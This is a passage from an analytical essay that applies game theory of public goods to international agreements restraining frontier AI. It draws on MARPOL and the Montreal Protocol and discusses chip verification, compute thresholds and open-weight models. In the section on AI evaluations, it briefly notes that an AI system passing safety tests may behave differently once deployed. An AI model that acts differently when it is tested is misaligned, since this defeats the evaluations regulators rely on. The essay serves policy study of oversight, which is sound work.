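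With a technology standard, a state needs less confidence in the others than under the weakest-link rule. It gains on average from adopting if each of the others is more than 44% likely to adopt, compared with about 89% when one dangerous programme could do all the damage. A single holdout also does little harm, since the other nine states still get 2 each.

This works only if outsiders miss most of the benefit. Suppose part of the 0.5 is a public good, such as a cleaner sea, that every state enjoys whether or not it adopts the standard.

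| Part of the 0.5 that outsiders also enjoy | Other adopters needed before a state gains by adopting |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 7 |
| 0.3 | No number is enough |

In the last row, the game is a prisoners' dilemma again. Each of the ten states would get 2.5 if all of them adopted, but a state that left adoption to the other nine would get 2.7.

### Oil tankers and access to ports

After delivering their cargo, oil tankers used to fill some of their empty tanks with seawater for ballast, rinse out the others, and then discharge the oily water at sea. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, estimates that tankers lost about 400 tons of oil on an average voyage, and a million tons or more a year in total. Governments tried to limit these discharges, but it was hard to catch a captain who broke the rules far from land. They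 kept to this approach for more than 50 years, according to Barrett and Dannenberg (2015), in *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*.

Governments changed their approach with MARPOL, the international convention on pollution from ships. They adopted it in 1973, revised it in 1978 and brought it into force in 1983. MARPOL kept limits on discharges but also required equipment. Large tankers built from 1980 onwards had to have segregated ballast tanks, which hold only seawater. Older ones could instead install equipment for washing their tanks with crude oil.

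An inspector in any port can check whether a tanker has the required equipment, and the port state can detain it if it doesn't. MARPOL members apply the same rules to ships from non-member countries, so an owner can't escape them by registering a ship elsewhere. Each additional port that insists on the standard makes a substandard tanker less useful. As more tankers meet the standard, ports can also turn the others away more easily. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that MARPOL made protecting the oceans a tipping game.

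In *Regime Design Matters*, Mitchell found much higher compliance with the equipment rule than with the discharge limits. The comparison is unusually informative because both rules applied to the same countries over the same period, and shipowners had strong economic reasons to violate both. However, the higher compliance may be due as much to how easy the equipment is to inspect as to any tipping effect. By December 2025, MARPOL had 162 member states with about 99% of the world's shipping tonnage, according to the encyclopedia article *International Maritime Organization*.

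### The ozone layer and access to markets

The Montreal Protocol relied on access to markets rather than access to ports. It banned trade between members and non-members in ozone-depleting chemicals, such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), and in products containing them. As more countries joined, non-members had fewer places to buy or sell these goods, and companies had more reason to produce substitutes. Negotiators had also intended to ban trade in products that were made using the chemicals but did not contain them, but experts found that this was not feasible.

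Twenty-four countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and every UN member later ratified it, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*. Developed countries phased out CFCs by 1995, and the rest of the world by 2010.

Barrett wrote in 2008 that members had never needed to impose the trade ban. The threat was credible because carrying it out would have benefited them by keeping production from moving to countries that had no limits.

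Countries had other reasons to join besides the ban. By July 2007, rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion towards developing countries' costs of complying, and the firms that made the old chemicals were the best placed to sell the new ones. But there is also some evidence of tipping. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) cite a study by Ulrich Wagner, who found that early ratifications led other countries to ratify because of the trade restriction.

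### Why a better technology may not be enough

Even a greatly improved technology can fail to give countries this kind of reason to adopt it. Barrett (2006), in *Climate Treaties and "Breakthrough" Technologies*, asked whether climate treaties would do better if they focused on developing and spreading new technologies. He concluded that they generally would not, except where a technology has increasing returns, meaning that each adoption makes the next more worthwhile.

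Hoel and de Zeeuw (2009), in *Can a focus on breakthrough technologies improve the performance of international environmental agreements?*, explain why. In Barrett's model, countries first pay for research and then decide whether to adopt the result at a fixed cost. Suppose each adoption costs 2.5 and is worth 1 to every country. As with other summation goods, the stable coalition is small. It has three members, and the other countries free ride.

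Hoel and de Zeeuw are more hopeful because further research might reduce the cost of adoption. Suppose that research costing 60 in total would lower the adoption cost to 1 per country, just low enough for each of ten countries to adopt out of self-interest. If each country contributes 6, each has a net gain of 3. The research budget is then a threshold good with a known threshold, so each country has good reason to pay its share if the others do.

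Research can also lower a tipping point, as Barrett (2022) points out in *Getting to Zero*. In the ten-state example, halving the cost of adoption to 1 reduces the number of other adopters needed from five to three. When outsiders receive 0.3 of the 0.5, the lower cost turns the prisoners' dilemma into a coordination game, and a state gains by adopting once six others have.

Barrett's candidates for this approach include new fuels for aircraft and ships, and cleaner ways of making steel and aluminium. But governments still have to agree on the standard. In October 2025, a committee of the International Maritime Organization, which oversees MARPOL, failed to adopt a new framework for ships' greenhouse gas emissions and adjourned for a year, as Clyde & Co's *MARPOL Annex VI (Prevention of Air Pollution from Ships)* reports.

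### Using trade in general as the reward

If a standard has no increasing returns of its own, members could try to create them by putting tariffs on all trade with outsiders. The economist William Nordhaus proposed doing this for climate change, assuming outsiders would agree not to retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg think such a promise would not be credible, and they show that retaliation makes joining much less attractive.

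In the ten-state summation example, a state gains 0.7 by running its programme while others restrain. Suppose that free trade with any other state is worth a fixed amount, which both sides lose if only one of them is a member.

| Value of free trade with each other state | Other members needed before a state gains by joining |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | No number is enough |
| 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 6 |
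| 1 | 5 |

A state does not benefit from joining unless more than half of the other nine states are members, however valuable trade is. Outsiders can still trade freely with one another, so a state that joins the smaller group loses more trade than it keeps. If each of the other states is equally likely to join or stay out, staying out is safer.

Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with groups of five students, who voted on whether to tie the gains from trade to contributions to a public good. Under one rule, a single vote created the link, and nobody had to contribute. Under the other, the link needed enough votes to pass the tipping point, and those who voted for it had to contribute. Twenty groups played each version, and the table shows the results from their last five rounds.

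| Gains from trade | Votes needed | Groups that linked | Contributions with the link | Contributions without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 of 5 | 80% | 94% | 17% |
| High | 3 of 5, with commitment | 95% | 99% | 36% |
| Low | 1 of 5 | 75% | 72% | 18% |
| Low | 4 of 5, with commitment | 75% | 100% | 25% |

Each figure in the last column comes from one to five groups, and the commitment rule guaranteed most of the contributions in the second and fourth rows. Still, the risk of acting too early is clear. When a single player could impose the link, groups that failed to coordinate rarely recovered. Groups that needed more votes took longer to try the link but seldom failed once they did. A coalition that wants to use trade to enforce AI restraint should therefore probably wait until it has enough members before restricting trade.

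### The price of a standard

A standard that is easy to enforce may cost more than necessary. Segregated ballast tanks added about $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, according to Mitchell. Careful handling of the oil could have protected the sea just as well and saved $17,000 a voyage, but nobody could be sure that captains would do it. Governments accepted the tanks partly to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more.

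People are often reluctant to make this trade. In their 2015 paper, Barrett and Dannenberg let groups of five students vote on whether to play a prisoners' dilemma or a tipping game. The prisoners' dilemma paid each player 10 if everyone cooperated and 5 if no one did. When the tipping game could also pay 10, all 20 groups were playing it by the second of four votes. When it could pay only 8, every group began with the prisoners' dilemma, and ten never left it. By the end, players in the prisoners' dilemma were contributing only 10% of the time, for a payoff of about 5.5, while the groups that had switched were soon earning 8.

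Barrett and Dannenberg made 20 other groups play the tipping game before any vote, and five failed to coordinate. A vote seems to have helped by showing players what the others intended to do.

The benefit of using the same standard as others helps a standard spread, but it can also keep that standard in place after a better one appears. Suppose all ten states have adopted the earlier standard, which now brings each of them 4.5 because they have already paid for it. A new standard also costs 2 but brings each adopter 1 for every other adopter, so each state would get 7 if all ten switched. A state that switched alone would get −2, and a state would gain by switching only once five others had done so.

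The Montreal Protocol largely avoided this problem because it restricted harmful chemicals without prescribing their replacements. Companies could use whichever substitute worked best and change it later. MARPOL prescribed the equipment, which made compliance easier to check but gave shipowners less freedom to find something cheaper.

### AI evaluations and access to markets

Governments could require an AI system to pass an agreed set of safety tests before developers can sell it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that regulators might eventually use independent tests to decide whether to authorise the riskiest systems. Developers would find a common set of tests more attractive as more countries accepted it, because passing once would let them sell in all those countries. Governments could also share the work of testing.

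Large economies control access to their own markets. The European Union's AI Act, for example, applies to general-purpose models sold in Europe wherever their developers are based. But exclusion would hurt a leading AI developer less than it hurts a tanker owner. A tanker that can't enter foreign ports is almost useless, while an American or Chinese developer can earn a great deal at home. A government could also use a dangerous system for its armed forces or for research without selling it. Market access is therefore a stronger incentive for firms that depend on exports than for a state that wants the system for itself.

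Evaluations also lack one of the main advantages of MARPOL's equipment rule, which is that a ballast tank is still there after the inspector leaves. An AI system that passes a test may behave differently in use.

### Reporting and security rules for data centres

Belfield describes rules under which companies would tell governments about large training runs, large data centres and how they protect their model weights. Governments could later send auditors. Under one proposal, an auditor would send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a late reply might mean a chip was busy with an undeclared training run. Companies would also have to improve their security. According to Belfield, no company in 2024 had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees.

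These rules may become less attractive as other countries adopt them. A developer that wants to avoid inspection will pay more for computing power in one of the last countries that allow secrecy, so a country can profit by staying out. Wider reporting makes it harder to hide a dangerous programme, but countries that stay out benefit from that too. National rules can also disappear quickly. The American reporting requirements that Belfield hoped to build on came from an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

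Members could make the rules attractive by attaching a private benefit to them. For example, they could allow their companies to store advanced model weights, or buy computing services, only in countries whose data centres pass inspection. Each new member would then give the others another place to do business. Cloud companies and AI developers, mostly in the United States and China, would control access to this network. An excluded state could construct its own buildings and power stations, but it would still need chips.

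### Chips that support verification

Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would reward states that have a certified system of AI regulation by letting only them import the most advanced AI chips. Each chip would have a unique identification number and be listed in an official registry. Later chips might also include hardware that helps inspectors check their location or detect tampering.

Very few companies control the supply of AI chips. Belfield notes that many production steps involve only one to three companies, while each item covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which controls nuclear exports, has between six and 59 manufacturers. Adoption also has some increasing returns. As adoption grows, the cost of designing a verification feature can be spread over more chips, and a shared registry covers more of the world's supply.

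Which states join matters more than how many. If the members controlled the entire supply of chips, a state without its own would have reason to accept their terms even if no other buyer did. But if even one independent supplier stayed out, buyers could turn to it instead. Control over chips is therefore close to a weakest-link good among the states that can supply them.

An excluded state might also build its own supply. In the summation example, suppose that civilian uses of imported chips are worth 1.5 to a state. If it has no other source, it loses those uses by refusing the agreement, and probably its dangerous programme too. But if it can make enough chips to run the programme, it gains 0.7 from running it while the others restrain. It is then better off outside the agreement if its own chips provide more than about 53% of the civilian value of the imported ones. A lead bonus would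 lower that figure.

China already makes AI chips, and the threat of exclusion gives it a reason to make more, so the threat may weaken the longer the members rely on it. A state that succeeded in making its own chips could also sell them to other outsiders, who would then have less reason to join.

Access to chips does little to restrain the states that control the supply, since nobody can exclude them from it. The leading powers could offer chips to help bring other states into an agreement, but they would need other reasons to hold back themselves. Supplying chips also brings a new member closer to being able to build the systems the agreement forbids, so the verification features would have to work before the chips were delivered.

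Belfield's proposals also assume that the most dangerous systems will continue to need enormous computing power in one place. If developers could train them with far fewer chips, or with chips scattered among many sites, the bottleneck would matter less. A chip standard designed for today's training methods might then be wrong, but it would already be built into hardware that states had bought. Negotiators could reduce this risk by specifying what inspectors must be able to find out and letting chip designers decide how, much as the Montreal Protocol let companies choose their substitutes.

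## How many states an agreement on AI restraint would need

Access to chips can reward states for joining an agreement, but negotiators still have to know which states they need. That depends on how the risks from different programmes combine and on how many states could build the forbidden systems. The table shows what each type of good requires. Its figures come from the ten-state examples, except for the figure of three, which comes from the standard model.

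| Type | Who must take part | Stable coalition | How it fails | AI activity it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | As many as possible, but no state is essential | Four of ten, or three in the standard model | Outsiders enjoy the safety and keep their programmes | Restraint, where each programme adds its own risk |
| Weakest-link | Every capable state | All ten, if they trust one another and a lead isn't worth too much | One capable state stays out, or members lose confidence | Restraint, where one programme could do all the damage; securing model weights comes close |
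| Best-shot | One state or group able to do the job | One, or four or five sharing the cost | Each waits for another to pay | Discovering alignment methods, writing standards |
| Threshold | Enough states to stay below the danger level | Seven if three programmes are known to be safe, four if the safe number could be anything from 0 to 9 | Nobody knows the danger level, or states quarrel over who may go ahead | Limiting the number of programmes, if anyone could find a safe number |

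Readiness for accidents mostly belongs in the first row. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that developers underinvest in it because the benefits are spread widely while the costs fall on whoever slows down or keeps capacity in reserve. Mengesha proposes a registry where developers, cloud companies and governments would file their emergency plans in advance. Each plan would be of some use even if others were missing.

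### Capable states and the others

As a weakest-link good, frontier AI restraint needs an agreement among all the states that could build a frontier AI system, but not among all of the world's nearly 200 states. A state that couldn't build one can't undermine restraint. Tuvalu, for example, couldn't build one if it wanted to, so its refusal to sign would leave the danger unchanged.

The list of capable states can change quickly because firms can move. If an American developer took its staff and chips to a country without limits on frontier AI, that country would become capable without any programme of its own.

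A state with no developers can also help others evade a limit, for example by renting them computing power. Under the American export rules in force in April 2026, Chinese customers could generally use chips in data centres outside China, according to the research group Epoch AI. There will be more places to rent from. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that countries outside Europe, excluding the United States and China, will have about 11% of the world's AI computing power by 2031, roughly twice Europe's share. It mentions large data centres planned in Australia, Malaysia and Japan.

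Other states matter because chips pass through them. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, identified other routes for restricted chips, including purchases by Chinese universities.

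An agreement could require less of these host states than of the capable ones. A host would have to register its data centres, admit inspectors and turn away customers who wanted to train a forbidden system. It would lose some business, but it wouldn't have to abandon a frontier programme, so it should be easier to persuade. Some hosts may not have to sign, because the US government can regulate what American cloud companies do in their foreign data centres, though it has less control over those owned by local firms.

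### Who is capable in 2026

Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That leaves about 18% for everyone else. Citing the same research, 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share of new computing power reached 78% in the first half of 2026.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. In 2024 Belfield thought that regulators could focus on five to ten of the largest companies. Epoch AI counts six leading Chinese developers, and adding them would bring the number to between ten and twenty.

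The number of states an agreement would need could grow even if nobody bought more chips. Epoch AI points out that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to the frontier developers. The owners of that other computing power could use it to train their own systems or rent it to a newcomer with enough money and skill.

The supply of chips depends on even fewer companies. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, and chips designed by Nvidia, an American company, provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). China's main alternative is Huawei. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 output to equal about 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, less than 4% of the 23 million it expects for Nvidia. Huawei's main difficulty is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. If it had to rely on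 Chinese memory alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

China has made up part of the difference by smuggling chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, though the figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up there.

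These figures understate China's ability to build dangerous systems. China has about a seventh of America's computing power, but its best published model is only about three months behind the best American ones. A count based on chips alone might leave out a state that could break the agreement.

The United States and China can clearly develop frontier AI. Britain is a borderline case, because many of Google DeepMind's researchers work in London but its parent company is American. Four other places matter because they control parts of the chip supply chain. Taiwan makes and packages the chips, South Korean companies are leading producers of the memory, and Japan and the Netherlands have restricted exports of the equipment that chip factories use. China is very unlikely to accept Taiwan as a party to a treaty, so the obligation might have to fall on TSMC through contracts or American export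 rules.

### How falling costs enlarge the coalition

The most advanced systems are becoming more expensive. Belfield expects that the data centre for a frontier training run in 2030 could require hundreds of billions of dollars, which only the richest companies and states could afford. But an agreement would forbid systems above some level of danger, and the cost of reaching a given level keeps falling. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* cites estimates that the computing cost of a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years.

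Which states are capable therefore depends on where an agreement sets its limit. Scholefield and colleagues found that proposals for international agreements tend to set lower limits than national laws do. The second column below assumes that an H100 runs at 40% of its top speed, and so performs about 10²¹ operations in a month.

| Training compute above which the rules would apply | H100 chips needed to reach it in a month |
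|---|---|
| 10²¹ operations (Miotti and Wasil) | 1 |
| 10²³ (Bilge) | 100 |
| 10²⁴ (Trager and colleagues) | 1,000 |
| 10²⁵ (PauseAI) | 10,000 |
| 10²⁶ (the lower end of a range that GCSP describes) | 100,000 |

Almost any state could obtain a hundred chips, while very few could obtain 100,000. A low limit leaves more room for error, but many more states could break the agreement. Negotiators who lower the limit each year to keep up with better training methods would face the same trade-off.

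A simple projection shows how fast the number of capable states might grow. Suppose that a forbidden system now requires a tenth of the world's stock of AI chips. The United States has 72% of the stock and China 10%, according to Epoch AI. Suppose that four other states have 2% each, ten have 0.5% each and fifty have 0.1% each. Suppose also that every state keeps its share, that the number of chips required falls tenfold every two years, and that the total stock grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which sales of new computing power have been growing according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

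The table compares this with a freeze on the stock of chips. It also shows how confident each capable state must be in each of the others before restraint is worthwhile in the earlier example, where one programme does all the damage.

| Years from now | Capable states if chips keep growing | Confidence required | Capable states if chips are frozen | Confidence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 33% | 2 | 33% |
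| 1 | 6 | 80% | 2 | 33% |
| 2 | 16 | 93% | 6 | 80% |
| 3 | 66 | 98% | 16 | 93% |

The freeze slows the spread by nearly half but doesn't stop it, because better methods still reduce the number of chips required. Stopping it would also require limits on research into more efficient training, or on publishing the results. The spread may also be faster than projected, since a tenfold fall every two years is near the bottom of the range of estimates that Barnett cites.

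If restraint is a summation good, the spread of capability does harm in a different way, by reducing the share of capable states in the coalition. The stable coalition in the ten-state example stays at four members, which would be four of six capable states after one year but only four of 66 after three.

### Published weights

A state that can download a dangerous system doesn't have to train one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long models with downloadable weights take to match the scores of closed ones. On 3 December 2026, the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

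Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models about four months behind closed ones, whether measured by test scores or by the length of tasks that models can complete. That length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That may not happen, because copying the leaders' work gets harder as the gap closes. The lag may also be longer than it appears if the leading companies have stronger models they haven't released.

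In the projection above, all 66 states would become capable in a little over two years as training costs fall. With published weights, they could become capable in three or four months if running the system took no more than 0.1% of the world's chips. Stanford HAI counts 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so 0.1% would be about 17,000 chips. That should be plenty to run a model, though perhaps not enough to use it on the scale that makes it dangerous. A state could also train a downloaded model further for much less than training one from scratch would cost.

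A limit on published weights would therefore do more than a chip freeze to keep the coalition small, but one country can't impose it alone. The lag would still have been 93 days if only the United States had banned open weights, because of Kimi, and 177 days if only China had, because of Ergo. The lag is a weakest-link good, since the most advanced published model determines it. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and declined to impose one. Mozilla favours open models, partly because they let communities build and own systems that no company would find profitable, such as speech models for the Māori language. A limit that applied only to the most dangerous systems would still allow most of those uses.

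### The membership that proposals assume

Published proposals differ widely in how many states they need. They don't sort restraint into the types used here, so the last column is an inference from their terms.

| Proposal | Members at the start | What restraint is taken to be |
|---|---|---|
| US-China agreement first | Two | Weakest-link good with two capable states |
| Allied project | The United States and its allies | Best-shot good, supplied by the leading group |
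| Conditional AI safety treaty (2025) | No fixed list, but it relies on states with AI safety institutes | Mostly a summation good |
| Agency modelled on nuclear institutions | Many states, including chip importers | Weakest-link good among states that might become capable |
| MIRI's draft agreement (2025) | Two, then nearly all others | Weakest-link good |
| Manchester Compact (2026) | Members of the G20 | Mainly coordination on common rules |

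The two leading powers have already discussed a narrow agreement. According to GCSP, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that Washington and Beijing would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. The protocol would protect both countries against theft and misuse while letting each continue its own programme, so an agreement on restraint would have to go much further.

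One objection to starting with two states is that a third would catch up while they waited. The projection above partly supports this, with six capable states after only a year. But the United States and China control much of what a third state would need. American companies design most of the chips, and Chinese developers publish the best open weights. If both governments restricted these supplies as well as their own programmes, they could gain time to bring in other states before those became capable. They would have to act early, because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them.

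Belfield proposes a club of allies in which the United States and its partners would gradually move frontier training into one joint public-private project with strict security. The proposal leaves agreements with adversaries to the last of its five phases. If the project replaced several competing programmes whose risks are independent, it would reduce the total danger. It might also be far enough ahead to develop defences for everyone, which is why the table lists it as best-shot.

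China would remain outside such an agreement, so if one programme could do all the damage, restraint by the allies alone would achieve nothing. China might also see the allies' project as a bid for dominance. Belfield could reply that a group with most of the world's chips could slow down without losing its lead. How much it could slow down depends partly on export policy. The think tank IFP estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if it banned all chip exports to China and nobody smuggled any, but less than four times as much if it allowed sales of Nvidia's B30A chip. But an advantage in chips doesn't translate directly into a lead in time. If China's developers are only three months behind, a four-month pause could put them ahead.

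Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would restrain developers only when auditors found a reason to. Above a compute threshold, auditors would examine a developer's models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The compute threshold only determines which systems the auditors examine, so it does not make this a treaty for a threshold good. Auditors would judge each system separately, and stopping each dangerous one would remove some risk, so the treaty would be useful even if some states stayed out.

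That assumes auditors can recognise a dangerous system, which is doubtful. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that evaluations are an immature science and that, according to Britain's institute, evaluations can't certify a system as safe. One reply, which they take from Miotti and Wasil, is to make developers prove that a system is safe instead of governments prove that it is dangerous. This avoids relying on a clean test result, but it makes the treaty stricter and probably harder to join. It also doesn't explain why Washington would let a network that included foreign institutes pause an American company's work.

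An agency modelled on nuclear institutions would start with a wider membership. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* describes an organisation that would set safety standards, help states apply them and possibly check compliance, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material. Belfield's version would grow out of the existing network of safety institutes, which in 2024 had members from ten countries and the EU but none from China. Access to chips would attract states that can't make their own. This design is better suited to preventing new dangerous programmes than to restraining existing ones, just as the IAEA's inspections did not disarm the nuclear powers.

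*International Institutions for Advanced AI* says adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides would probably be highly difficult. It adds that the major powers could still share an interest in safety, and that an agency might manage competition among smaller states even if it couldn't inspect the largest ones. Such an agency would complement an agreement between the major powers. The agency might also arrive late. Belfield notes that the nuclear regime took decades to build, and if the cost of a given AI capability falls tenfold every two years, it will fall 100,000-fold in ten.

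MIRI's draft comes closest to treating restraint as a pure weakest-link good, because it aims for restraint by nearly every state. A government that thinks the risks add up could object that this gives up too much. In the summation example, stopping half the programmes would remove half the damage without pursuing the last reluctant state. MIRI could reply that nobody knows how the risks combine, and that stopping too few programmes would be much worse than stopping too many. The world may not survive if it stops only half the programmes when it needed to stop them all, whereas stopping more than necessary would only lose it some of the benefits of AI for a time. The reply is persuasive if the danger is as great as MIRI believes, but a government that thinks the danger is small will give more weight to the lost benefits.

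The British proposal has the broadest initial membership and the least definite obligations. In November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a Manchester Compact, which Britain will pursue through its presidency of the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's four guardrails: people can control AI and intervene when it goes wrong, developers disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts can check developers' work, and AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

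Disclosure, reporting and independent checks mostly require coordination, but the guardrail on human control could require restraint. If developers couldn't show that people would remain in control of a system, a government that took the guardrail seriously would have to stop them from building it. The announcement doesn't say whether a government would do so.

Britain can't make such a compact effective by itself. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the compact needs the United States and China. The G20 includes both of these states, which an agreement needs most, as well as Japan, South Korea and Australia, but not Taiwan or Malaysia. Its members usually decide by consensus, which could reduce the compact to whatever the most reluctant of them will accept. Britain could still help without waiting for the others. It has offered other countries the expertise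 of its AI Security Institute, and they could all use one good set of tests.
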